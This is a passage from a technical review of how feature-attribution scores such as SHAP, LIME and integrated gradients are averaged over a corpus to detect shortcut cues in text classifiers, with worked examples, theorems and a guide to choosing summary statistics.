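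The same procedure gave mixed results for gender bias. In a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses, a measure of the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell from .338 to .149. In a classifier for abusive language, the crowd workers' choices made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which combine an insult with a mention of gender, so the workers left those features on. Switching off every feature that involved gender mostly reduced the bias but lowered F1 by up to 4%. The procedure would take far more work for BERT, whose final vector has 768 features instead of 30.

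Wang and colleagues retrained their classifiers with the confirmed shortcut words masked, and gained little. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 got slightly worse on electronics reviews. In the occupation task, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, but only because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. These results suggest that most of the words on the lists did little harm, or that the retrained models relied on other cues instead.

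Du and colleagues trained the model, without changing the text, to be less confident on examples with a high "shortcut degree". This measure combines how well an example matches their marked words with how little its attributions change after the first pass through the training data. On HANS, a test set for models that rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.0%. Assigning the same degrees to examples at random still raised it to 55.3%, so about half of the gain did not depend on finding shortcuts. On a harder subset of MNLI, however, the real degrees raised accuracy from 75.4% to 77.1%, while the random ones lowered it to 73.7%. The measure therefore carries some information, even if the comparison with word counts behind it is shaky.

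### Larger models

Later studies have mostly stayed with small classifiers. *DBR* (2025) again uses integrated gradients to identify shortcut tokens in language-understanding models. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to RoBERTa-sized models to list the words that characterise classes of interest to social psychologists. They deliberately overfit their classifier to a small labelled dataset to make the classes more distinct. This may help describe the classes, but it would also exaggerate any accidental correlations in the data.

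No published study seems to rank or cluster attributions over a whole corpus for a generative model of current size. One obstacle is that a classifier has a single output to explain, while a 500-token answer has 500, each with its own scores for all the tokens before it. For 100,000 prompts, that would be 50 million sets of scores, and researchers would still have to decide how to combine them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that standard attribution methods struggle with large language models because their output is so extensive and interactive. It instead trains a separate, smaller model to score how well each sentence of a response fits each sentence of the prompt. These scores explain the large model only to the extent that the smaller one imitates it accurately.

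The closest counterpart is *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which traces how a large language model uses actors' names as a shortcut when classifying film reviews. It introduces an attribution method, based on the attention heads that change the prediction, that separates the names from other words better than existing methods. But the names were inserted for the study, so the researchers already knew which words to look for.

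## How the choice of average changes the ranking

Researchers who rank words by attribution have to reduce thousands of scores per word to a single number. Wang and colleagues took a signed mean, Saynova and colleagues divided a sum by the number of occurrences, and Ebert and colleagues kept the largest score in each text. Given the same scores, one method can rank a shortcut first while another ranks it too low to be noticed.

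Suppose a token has the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ across a corpus. Its signed mean *m*, mean absolute value *a* and root mean square *r* are

$$m=\frac1n\sum_i s_i,\qquad a=\frac1n\sum_i|s_i|,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The mean absolute value is the usual choice. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten machine-learning developers, and all ten used rankings by mean absolute value. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, name the mean square as the other common summary of SHAP scores. The mean square ranks words in the same order as *r*.

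### When positive and negative scores cancel

Suppose a classifier outputs a score for "positive", and the token "10" appears in both "10/10" and "2/10". If the attribution to "10" is +0.4 in 50 reviews and −0.4 in 50 others, its signed mean is 0, the same as for a token the model ignores, but its mean absolute value and root mean square are both 0.4.

However, dropping the signs loses the direction of a word's effect. A developer can keep it by averaging separately over the reviews the model classifies as positive and as negative. If the model follows the ratings, this gives means of +0.4 and −0.4. But each mean then uses half the data, and neutral words appear to favor one class. With integrated gradients, for example, the scores in a review classified as positive will usually have a positive sum, so even "the" will tend to have a positive mean there.

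The root mean square gives large scores more weight than the mean absolute value. A token that always scores 0.4 has a value of 0.4 under both. A token that scores 0.8 in a quarter of its texts and 0.1 in the rest has a mean absolute value of 0.275 but a root mean square of 0.41, so the two statistics rank these tokens in opposite orders. The root mean square is also more sensitive to outliers. A token with one score of 5 and 99 scores of zero has a root mean square of 0.5, which would rank it above both of the other tokens.

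*CIMLA* (Dibaeinia and Sinha, 2023) uses the root mean square to look for genes whose regulation changes in a disease. It trains one model on healthy samples and another on diseased ones, subtracts one model's SHAP scores from the other's in each diseased sample, and takes the root mean square of the differences. A regulator that gains influence in some samples and loses it in others therefore still gets a high score.

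Squaring also has theoretical support. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) prove in *VARSHAP* that variance is the only measure of spread that satisfies their axioms, which include treating rises and falls alike. But their axioms concern how a model's output varies around a single input, so they give little reason to prefer squares when averaging over a corpus. A more practical reason to square is that the square is smooth at zero, where the absolute value has a kink. Whitehouse and colleagues had to smooth out that kink before they could derive confidence intervals for the mean absolute value.

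Some cancellation happens within a single text's scores, before they are averaged over the corpus, and no corpus statistic can undo it. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) points out that a SHAP score is itself an average over combinations of the other features. A word that adds 0.4 in half of the combinations and subtracts 0.4 in the other half can score zero in a text where it matters. Gradient methods have a similar problem when they reduce a token's gradient vector to one number. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways of doing this, the mean and the Euclidean length. For a two-dimensional gradient with values +0.3 and −0.3, the mean is 0 and the length is 0.42.

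### Why unsigned averages never reach zero

Suppose a token has no effect and its scores are pure noise around zero, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Its signed mean shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows, but its mean absolute value does not. For normally distributed noise it settles at

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma=0.08$$

and the root mean square settles at 0.1. More texts only make these values more precise.

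This noise floor makes weak effects hard to see. A token that adds 0.05 in every text, with the same noise, has a mean absolute value of 0.090, barely more than the 0.080 of a token with no effect. The signed means of these two tokens are 0.05 and 0. Some tokens also have noisier scores than others. A token with no effect and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a mean absolute value of 0.16, so it would rank above a token that scores exactly 0.15 every time.

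Experiments on simulated tables, where the relevant features are known, show something similar. In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021), three of six features were unrelated to the target. With little noise in the data, SHAP gave them less importance than the relevant features. With more noise, it gave them about as much importance as two of the three relevant ones. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) discusses a correction for this effect, which shrinks each feature's scores on the training data according to how well they agree with its scores on other data.

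Such a correction may remove too much for a developer looking for shortcuts. If a model has fitted an accidental pattern in its training data, it does use that pattern, so a high score for it is correct. The developer wants to remove only the noise from the attribution method.

This is possible with LIME, because it works from randomly altered copies of a text and a second run has independent noise. The developer can run LIME twice, multiply each token's two scores and average the products. For the token with no effect, the average tends to 0. For the token that adds 0.05, it tends to 0.0025, whose square root is the correct 0.05. This doubles the computation. It also does not correct systematic errors, and *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that LIME tends to overestimate the importance of irrelevant variables. The method does not help with gradient scores,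 because a second run on the same model gives the same numbers.

### Tokens that decide a few texts

Suppose "3" occurs in 1,000 reviews. In 50 of them it is part of a rating and scores 0.8 in size. In the other 950, which mention "3 friends" or "3 hours", it scores 0.02. Its mean absolute value is

$$\frac{50\times0.8+950\times0.02}{1000}=0.059$$

A mild word such as "slow" that scores 0.1 everywhere would rank above "3" by the mean, although "3" decides the outcome in 50 reviews and "slow" may decide none. The root mean square ranks "3" above "slow", with 0.18 against 0.1.

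Okeson and colleagues found that the ranking of features depended on how the scores were summarized in a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had a higher mean absolute score than hours worked per week (0.73 versus 0.43), but were among the three most important features for fewer people (20% versus 34%). Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, the highest score minus the lowest, because a few people had extreme losses.

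They also tried the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the scores. This guards against single outliers, but it can miss any shortcut that applies to fewer than 5% of texts. If "3" were part of a rating in 40 of the 1,000 reviews instead of 50, this range would be close to zero for "3".

None of these summaries shows which reviews are affected. Averaging the reviews where "/" or "out of" follows the "3" separately from the rest would recover the two values, 0.8 and 0.02, but a developer would have to suspect the shortcut already to split the reviews this way. Clustering the reviews by their attribution scores, as Ebert and colleagues did, can separate the 50 from the 950 even if the developer doesn't suspect the shortcut.

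A clustering algorithm can find groups in anything, including pure noise. If noise centered on zero has a standard deviation of 0.1, splitting it at zero produces one group with a mean of +0.08 and another with a mean of −0.08. So a difference in scores between two clusters is not evidence that the model treats them differently. A difference in something the algorithm did not use, such as the words around the "3", would be better evidence, especially if it appears again in new texts.

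Several methods for regional explanations develop this idea by averaging over groups of cases that a model treats alike. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) builds a tree with a separate LIME-style explanation for every case at the bottom and one explanation for the whole dataset at the top. A penalty pulls similar explanations together, and raising it merges them into larger clusters. A developer can stop at a level where the groups still differ in an interesting way.

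In *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019) explain each prediction by averaging the attributions of the ten training examples with the most influence on it, weighted by that influence. They scored each method by the share of a decision tree's features that it recovered. For one network trained on *Titanic* passenger data, the share was 63% with plain integrated gradients and 88% with the weighted average. This is weak evidence about the network, which may have relied on different features from the tree.

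Amoukou and Brunel question whether scores for single cases are a sound basis for such groups. They consider a model that uses one set of features when a switch is on and another when it is off. SHAP can credit the unused set because it also averages over combinations in which the switch is unknown. For example, suppose a classifier uses a review's rating if it has one and its prose if it does not. If half of all reviews have ratings and the features are independent, the prose in a rated review gets a quarter of the score it would get from a model that always used the prose.

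Their own method, R-LOCO, instead measures how much worse the prediction for each case becomes when the model is trained without a given feature. It then clusters the cases by these losses and reports the average loss within each cluster. This avoids the problem with the switch but requires an extra model for every feature, which means 28,000 models for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. R-LOCO therefore suits tables with a few dozen columns much better than text.

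### Rare words and common words

Word frequency changes rankings even if every score is exact. The table describes four words in an imaginary corpus of 1,000 reviews. All scores are absolute values. "Boring" occurs five times in each review that contains it, and "the" occurs ten times in every review.

| Word | Reviews with it | Mean per occurrence | Mean total per review with it | Sum over the corpus | Reviews where it scores highest |
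|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lugubrious | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1 |
| boring | 40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 40 | 10 |
| awful | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60 | 80 |
| the | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 300 | 0 |

The mean per occurrence ranks "lugubrious" first, the mean per review ranks "boring" first, and the sum ranks "the" first. "Awful", which the developer would probably most want to know about, comes first only when words are ranked by how often they score highest.

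*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) reports the same pattern with Anchor, a method that marks a word if keeping it nearly always preserves the prediction when other words change. The paper applies Anchor to a classifier that detects spam among toy reviews. Ranking words by the square root of the number of times Anchor marked them, which gives the same order as the plain count, put "it", "the", "to" and "this" in the top ten for genuine reviews. Dividing the count by the number of times each word occurs instead produced "narrower", "tipping", "mouths" and "files". With this division, a word that occurs only once and is marked gets the highest possible score.

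Two tests of these rankings seem to contradict each other. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, deleted words from each text in the order of the global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Ranking by the square root of the summed LIME scores did only slightly better than deleting words at random, while the mean per text did much better. In Mor and colleagues' test, the mean did worst.

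The results probably differ because the two studies deleted words differently. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every text, so their result depended on how the words were ranked within each text. Ranking by the sum fails on this test because "the" and "and" are deleted first. Mor and colleagues removed only the top 20 words for a class and left texts without those words unchanged. Words like "mouths" occur in so few reviews that deleting 20 of them has little effect. So the mean can pick the important word in a given text well and still produce a useless list for the corpus.

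The simplest remedy for rare words is a minimum count. Mor and colleagues tried five occurrences, and Wang and colleagues' penalty on rare tokens applies the same idea gradually. Either method will hide a rare shortcut. Mor and colleagues also propose a score that allows for mistaken marks. With their settings, the score is twice a word's share of all marked words minus its share of all unmarked words. A common word that makes up 2% of marked words and 5% of unmarked words scores −0.01, while a rarer word that makes up 0.5% of marked words and 0.05% of unmarked words scores about +0.01.

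The correction works only partly, since "not", "but" and "it" stay in the top ten for genuine toy reviews. In a set of tweets about the coronavirus, the correction moves "corona" and "co" from the top 15 for positive tweets to around 750th place. Demoting "corona" does no harm, because the word must occur in very many of the tweets. But "co" is probably left over from Twitter's shortened web addresses. If the classifier treats links as a sign of a positive tweet, the correction has hidden a shortcut.

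Averaging over all texts, including those without the word, brings frequency back in. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, notes that in a linear model a SHAP score is the coefficient times the distance of the feature from its average. For a word with a coefficient *w* that occurs in a share *p* of texts, the mean absolute score over the whole corpus is then

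$$2\,|w|\,p\,(1-p)$$

A word with a coefficient of 2 that occurs in 1% of texts has a mean absolute attribution of 0.04, so it ranks below a word with a coefficient of 0.2 that occurs in half of them, which has 0.10. Främling argues that importance should be defined as the coefficient. This seems right for finding shortcuts, because a cue that is rare in one corpus may be common in the texts the model later has to classify.

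Attribution methods do not all score each occurrence of a repeated word separately. LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once (*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, 2024), so it gives the word one score per text. Dividing a word's summed LIME scores by its number of occurrences would therefore penalise it for repetition. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) reports that Anchor's results depend on how often a text repeats a word, even when the classifier checks only whether the word is present.

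When there are many classes, an average can also hide a word that matters for only one of them. "Puck" may determine whether a model classifies a newsgroup post as hockey but have no effect on the other 19 groups. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore weight each word's summed score by how concentrated it is in one class, measured by entropy. In their deletion test, this weighting beat the mean on 20 Newsgroups, but the mean did slightly better on sentiment, which has only two classes.

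### Scores on different scales

All of these averages treat a score of 0.1 the same in every text, although its meaning usually differs between texts. If the scores in a text add up to 0.9 and every token contributes equally, each token gets 0.09 in a 10-token text and 0.0045 in a 200-token text. Short texts then dominate the averages. Mor and colleagues used only texts of at most 200 characters, because in longer texts single tokens had less influence and Anchor marked fewer of them.

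Scores measured in probability also shrink when the model is already confident. A classifier turns its raw score for a class, the logit, into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Suppose "excellent" always adds 2 to the logit. In a review that would otherwise have a logit of 0, it raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.88, a change of 0.38. In a glowing review with a logit of 4, it raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.998, a change of less than 0.02. The word has the same effect on the logit in both reviews, but its score in terms of probability is about 25 times smaller in the second.

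In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) compute SHAP scores for the log-odds (another name for the logit), the probability and the yes-or-no decision of a simple model with two features. The choice of output can change the sign of a feature's score and which feature matters most, as well as the size of the scores, and these differences persist in averages over many cases. For example, when both features are at their average values, their log-odds scores are zero, but their probability scores are positive if the model leans towards "yes", because knowing a feature's value also reduces uncertainty.

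Sarpong and Commey use the logit throughout their survey, and it is usually better than the probability for finding shortcuts. A rating often accompanies prose that supports the same label, so the classifier is already confident and the rating adds little to the probability. Its score for the logit doesn't shrink in this way. A third option is to explain the loss, which measures the model's error on the correct label. With the usual loss, gradients shrink in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. They are 50 times smaller at *p* = 0.99 than at *p* = 0.5, so an average of scores based on them mostly describes texts where the model gives the correct label a low probability.

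Normalising each text's scores by the sum of their absolute values turns them into shares, so a text with a saturated output counts as much as any other. Text length still matters, since a token's equal share is 10% in a 10-token text and 0.5% in a 200-token text. Ebert and colleagues scale each text's scores to unit Euclidean norm, which reduces this gap from a factor of 20 to about 4.5. Replacing the scores with ranks, or counting how often a token is in the top three, reduces the effect of length further, although a token still has to outrank more tokens in a long text.

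Normalising removes the difference between a text where a word decided the outcome and one where nothing mattered. If "awful" scores 0.6 in one review and the other words total 0.2, its share is 75%, the same as for "film" in a review where it scores 0.006 and the other words total 0.002. Discarding texts whose scores are all tiny would help, but it would add another arbitrary cutoff.

*TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) compares two language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, by scaling each model's final averages to add up to 1. Scaling at this later stage makes the two models comparable but does not correct for differences between texts.

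### Words in pieces and credit in shares

*DePass* (2025) shows the word "Catalonia" split into two tokens, "Catal" and "onia", and notes that scores may disperse across the pieces. Suppose the pieces score +0.5 and −0.3. The word's score is 0.2 if a developer adds the two scores, 0.5 if they keep only the larger, and 0.8 if they add the absolute values. A ranking of tokens would list the pieces instead of the word, and a piece that occurs in several words would get a score averaged over all of them.

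Havaldar and colleagues add up the scores of each word's pieces, which leaves a text's total score unchanged, and then take the absolute value of each word's score, which usually changes the total. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest score among a word's pieces, which favours long words because each piece is another chance of a high score. If the scores are noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a three-piece word scores 0.085 on average and a one-piece word scores 0.

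The effect of how scores are combined seems to depend on the task. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combines token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt, and taking the maximum instead of the sum did not change the overall trend. For speech classifiers, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that masking whole words is much more reliable than computing finer scores and combining them afterwards. LIME can also mask whole words in text, but gradient methods have to combine the scores of each word's pieces.

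Separate words can also share credit. If a classifier calls a review positive when it contains "Steven" or "Spielberg", and the two always occur together, SHAP gives each word half the credit. A name worth 1.0 then appears in the ranking as two words with 0.5 each, below an independent word with 0.6. Deleting one word at a time gives both zero, because the other is still there. With five interchangeable words, SHAP would give each only 0.2. In practice, the split may be uneven or unstable. In one set of simulations, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found that correlation between two features raised the SHAP importance of one of them and made it vary more.

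The remedy is to add up the scores of related words within each text before averaging. Havaldar and colleagues do something similar with topics, taken from a published word list or from an algorithm that groups words by the texts they occur in. In five-star Yelp reviews, DistilRoBERTa gave more weight to words about dining than GPT-2 did, while GPT-2 gave more to negative words. Thirty topics are much easier to read than tens of thousands of tokens. But a shortcut will show up only if its words fall into the same topic, and there is no reason to expect a topic that groups "3", "/" and "10".

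### Matching the statistic to the question

Okeson and colleagues showed seven developers four rankings of the same features, by mean absolute value, full range, trimmed range and frequency in the top three. Five of the seven looked for features whose rank differed between the lists, either to understand the model or to start debugging it. One noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, a nearly impossible value that suggested an error in the data. The developers also became less sure of what the model had learned, as the researchers had hoped, but they worried about how long it would take to compare four lists in ordinary work.

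Computing several statistics from the same scores takes almost no extra compute, so the main limit is the time the reader has to examine them. The table shows which statistic to start with for each question.

| Question | Statistic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the token push towards one label across the corpus? | Signed mean | Opposite effects cancel |
| Does the model respond to the token in either direction? | Mean absolute value, compared with the noise floor | Noisy tokens rank too high |
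| Does the token have a large effect in a minority of texts? | Root mean square | A few outliers can dominate |
| How often is the token among the most important in a text? | Share of texts where it ranks in the top three | Counts texts where nothing mattered much |
| Which texts does it affect? | Averages within clusters or under a stated condition | Clustering finds groups even in noise |
| How strong is a word's effect when it occurs? | Mean over the texts that contain it, with a minimum count | Misses words below the minimum |
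| Which words contribute most to the outputs overall? | Sum over the corpus | Common words with tiny scores rank high |
| Does a phrase or a group of words matter? | Sum over the group in each text, then an average | Somebody has to choose the groups |

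## What a small or large average allows one to conclude

Someone who has ranked 30,000 tokens by average attribution will probably read only the top of the list. This can mislead them, because a token with a small average may still affect the model considerably, and one with a large average may hardly affect it. Most of the theory on this concerns SHAP, so it helps to define SHAP precisely.

SHAP explains the output of a model *f* for an input *x* with *d* features. It starts from an input drawn at random from the data and switches the features to their values in *x*, one at a time. The SHAP value of feature *i* is the change in the expected output when *i* switches, averaged over every possible order:

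$$\phi_i(x)=\frac1d\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-v_S(x)\big],\qquad v_S(x)=\mathbb{E}\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})$$

Here *S* is the set of features that have already switched, and the random input *X* supplies the values of the others. There are 2^*d* such sets, so in practice people use approximations. The most common is KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of the sets, much as LIME does. A feature's aggregate SHAP value is the mean of $|\phi_i(x)|$ over the data.

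### Zero on all the data

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that an aggregate of zero doesn't mean a feature can be ignored, because the model may depend on the feature even if its SHAP value is zero for every input in the data.

A made-up example with two features shows how this can happen. The data contain only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), equally often, but the model also gives an output for (0,1) and (1,0).

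| Input | In the data? | Output | SHAP value of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | yes | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | no | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) | no | 1 | 0.5 |

The average output over the two data points, (0,0) and (1,1), is 0.5. To explain the output at (0,0), suppose feature 1 is set to 0 first. Feature 2 is still random, so the output is 0 or 2, and the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. If feature 1 is set second, feature 2 is already 0, and the expected output falls from 0.5 to 0. The two changes cancel, so the SHAP value of feature 1 is 0. It is also 0 at (1,1), where the changes are from 0.5 to 1 and from 1.5 to 1. Yet flipping feature 1 alone changes the output by 1 at either data point. Over all four possible inputs, the mean absolute SHAP value of feature 1 is 0.25.

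In this example, feature 2 alone still determines the output on the data, so ignoring feature 1 arguably loses nothing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a stronger example. Their data lie on a ring, so most values of feature 2 occur on both its left and right sides. The function takes different values on the two sides, so feature 2 alone cannot determine it, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero everywhere on the ring. They found this function with a linear program, which sets the outputs away from the ring to cancel feature 1's effect on the ring. This works because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs.

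They also found examples on a nine-cell grid where only four cells contain data. The next table is a constructed example of this kind. The cells with data are in bold and are equally common.

| | Feature 1 = 0 | Feature 1 = 1 | Feature 1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 = 0 | 3 | **1** | 0 |
| Feature 2 = 1 | **0** | 1 | **1** |
| Feature 2 = 2 | 3 | **1** | 0 |

In the middle row, feature 1 determines whether the output on the data is 0 or 1, but its SHAP value is zero in all four bold cells. In the bold cell on the left, for example, switching feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.5, and switching it second lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.

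These functions are contrived, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces them. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that others have exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

### Shuffling the columns

The problem comes from mixed inputs, which combine values that never occur together in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore define the extended support, which contains every combination of the values each feature takes in the data. It has four points in the first example and nine in the second. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on that feature there.

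The proof splits the SHAP value into two averages, *A* over sets that include feature *i* and *B* over sets that leave it out. *B* cannot depend on *i*. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, *A* equals *B*, so *A* cannot depend on *i* either. The hard part is to show that *f* can be recovered from *A* without reintroducing *i*, so *f* does not depend on *i*. The proof works only if *A* and *B* agree on mixed inputs as well as on the data.

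The practical remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently, compute SHAP values on the shuffled table and average their absolute values. In the nine-cell example, this raises the aggregate for feature 1 from 0 to 0.34.

Real averages are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small ones. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the average over shuffled data is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its estimation error.

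The factor $d^2$ makes this bound very weak for text. A function that always outputs 1/2 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound improves on this only when ε is below $0.25/d^2$. That threshold is 0.0025 for 10 features but about 0.000006 for a text of 200 tokens. The error is also averaged over shuffled inputs, and real sentences make up a tiny share of those, so a function could have a low average error and still match the model badly on every real review.

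Shuffling is awkward for text. In a table of patients, a shuffled row might combine one person's age with another's weight, which is often plausible. For reviews, someone has to choose what counts as a column. If the columns are word positions, a shuffled review takes its first word from one review and its second from another, producing something like "The was Spielberg of not". If each column records whether a certain word occurs, the result is a random collection of words.

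Suppose "3", "/" and "10" appear together in 10% of reviews and never apart. After this second kind of shuffling, all three appear together in only 0.1% of texts. If a classifier reacts only to complete ratings, the remedy would therefore shrink the average for the shortcut the developer wants to find. The classifier might also react strongly to incoherent text in ways it never does to real reviews. An exact zero after shuffling would still be informative, but one could not conclude much about real text from a non-zero average.

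Attribution software for text often avoids such mixtures by replacing absent words with a fixed mask token, which Sarpong and Commey call a single-reference value function. The theorem assumes replacement values drawn from the data, so it does not directly cover masking.

### Impossibility results for a single input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that can seem to rule out using SHAP or integrated gradients to find shortcuts. The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear, as these two are. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

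Suppose a user must decide from a feature's score on one input which of two claims about the model is true, for example that its output changes when the feature changes slightly, or that it doesn't. By the theorem, the worst-case sensitivity and specificity of any decision rule based on the score add up to at most 1, the total that a coin flip achieves.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline *b*, so if a model has only one feature, that feature's score must equal $f(x)-f(b)$. One such model's output might rise steadily from 0 at *b* to 1 at *x* and keep rising. Another's might reach 1 before *x* and stay flat around it. The feature gets a score of 1 in both, but a small change to *x* affects only the first model's output.

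The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to averages over texts. It concerns the worst case in a rich class of models, such as neural networks, that includes piecewise linear functions. It also assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or masked has only two. Masking the word is also the change a developer wants to know about, so the baseline falls within the range.

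The theorem also assumes that the user has the score at only one input. In the one-feature case, knowing the score at every input would determine the whole function, up to a constant. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Bhattacharjee and colleagues' positive result, which uses scores from the entire extended support. A corpus average falls somewhere between these two cases, because it uses scores from many inputs but reduces them to one number.

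The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores, but later papers sometimes describe it too broadly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it shows completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tables and three image datasets. The task was to tell from a feature's score whether small changes to the feature would affect the output unusually strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues think these two methods sometimes did better because the task concerns the model's behaviour close to a given input. The results are evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived functions, but none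 of the datasets contained text.

### Used, informative or helpful

A large average, like any non-zero score, shows that the model responds to the feature on some input, because SHAP as defined above gives a score of exactly zero to a feature that the model ignores. That input may be a mixture that nobody would write.

To keep the inputs realistic, some researchers draw the missing features from their conditional distribution, meaning their distribution given the known features. But this can give credit to features the model ignores. For example, a model could output feature 2 and ignore feature 1 on the earlier data points (0,0) and (1,1). Knowing feature 1 reveals feature 2, so conditional SHAP splits the credit equally, and each feature gets a mean absolute value of 0.25. In film reviews, "3 out of 10" could get a high conditional score even if the model reads only the prose, because low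 ratings accompany harsh prose.

Gnasso (2026) argues in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that the two versions measure different things. The conditional version shows which features carry information about the prediction, while the original, or marginal, version measures the effect of changing them. Spurious reliance is about what the model uses, so the marginal version is the better starting point despite its strange inputs.

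A feature can also affect the model without making it more accurate. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, measures how much each feature reduces the model's loss. It applies the SHAP formula to

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\bar f,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, *Y* is the correct answer, $\bar f$ is the model's average prediction and $f_S$ is its expected prediction when it knows only the features in *S*. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss, and a negative score means that the feature makes predictions worse.

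Suppose a feature moves a prediction up or down by 0.4 at random, independently of everything else. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.4. Under squared error it adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the loss, so its SAGE value is −0.16. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP would place this feature near a useful one whose effect on the output is the same size.

SAGE will not expose a shortcut on a test set where the shortcut works. If ratings in film reviews help the classifier on that test set, they get a high score, as a good feature would. The score should fall on reviews where ratings are misleading, so comparing scores on the two datasets could reveal the problem. In a similar test on a bank's marketing data, Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a test set, and the SAGE value of "month" fell well below its value on the original data.

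Computing SAGE directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than averaging SHAP explanations of the loss. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional distributions, but their algorithm samples from marginal ones, so it also evaluates the model on inputs that mix features from different examples.

### How many findings are due to chance

If a developer tests each of 30,000 tokens at the 5% level and no token matters, about 1,500 will look significant by chance. If 300 tokens do matter and the test detects all of them, the other 29,700 will still produce about 1,485 false positives, so about 83% of the tokens that look significant will be false positives.

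The test also needs a sensible null hypothesis. A mean absolute score is above zero even for pure noise, so testing it against zero would flag nearly every token. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) instead test whether the prediction differs from what they would expect after replacing the feature with an uninformative substitute. One of their two methods is too slow for large problems but provably controls the false discovery rate, which Ravuru and Srivastava also try to do for word counts. The other is approximate, and they applied it to image and language models.

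The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The procedure then reports the first *k* tokens. If *q* is 10% and the procedure reports 300 of 30,000 tokens, the cutoff is 0.001. Chance alone would put about 30 tokens below that cutoff, which is 10% of the list. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would require a p-value below 0.0000017. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but it misses more real ones.

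The standard guarantee for this procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Scores for words in the same text can depend on each other in many ways, and completeness means that some must fall as others rise. For feature importance, Gnasso suggests the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which allows any dependence between tests. With 30,000 tokens, it makes every cutoff about 11 times stricter.

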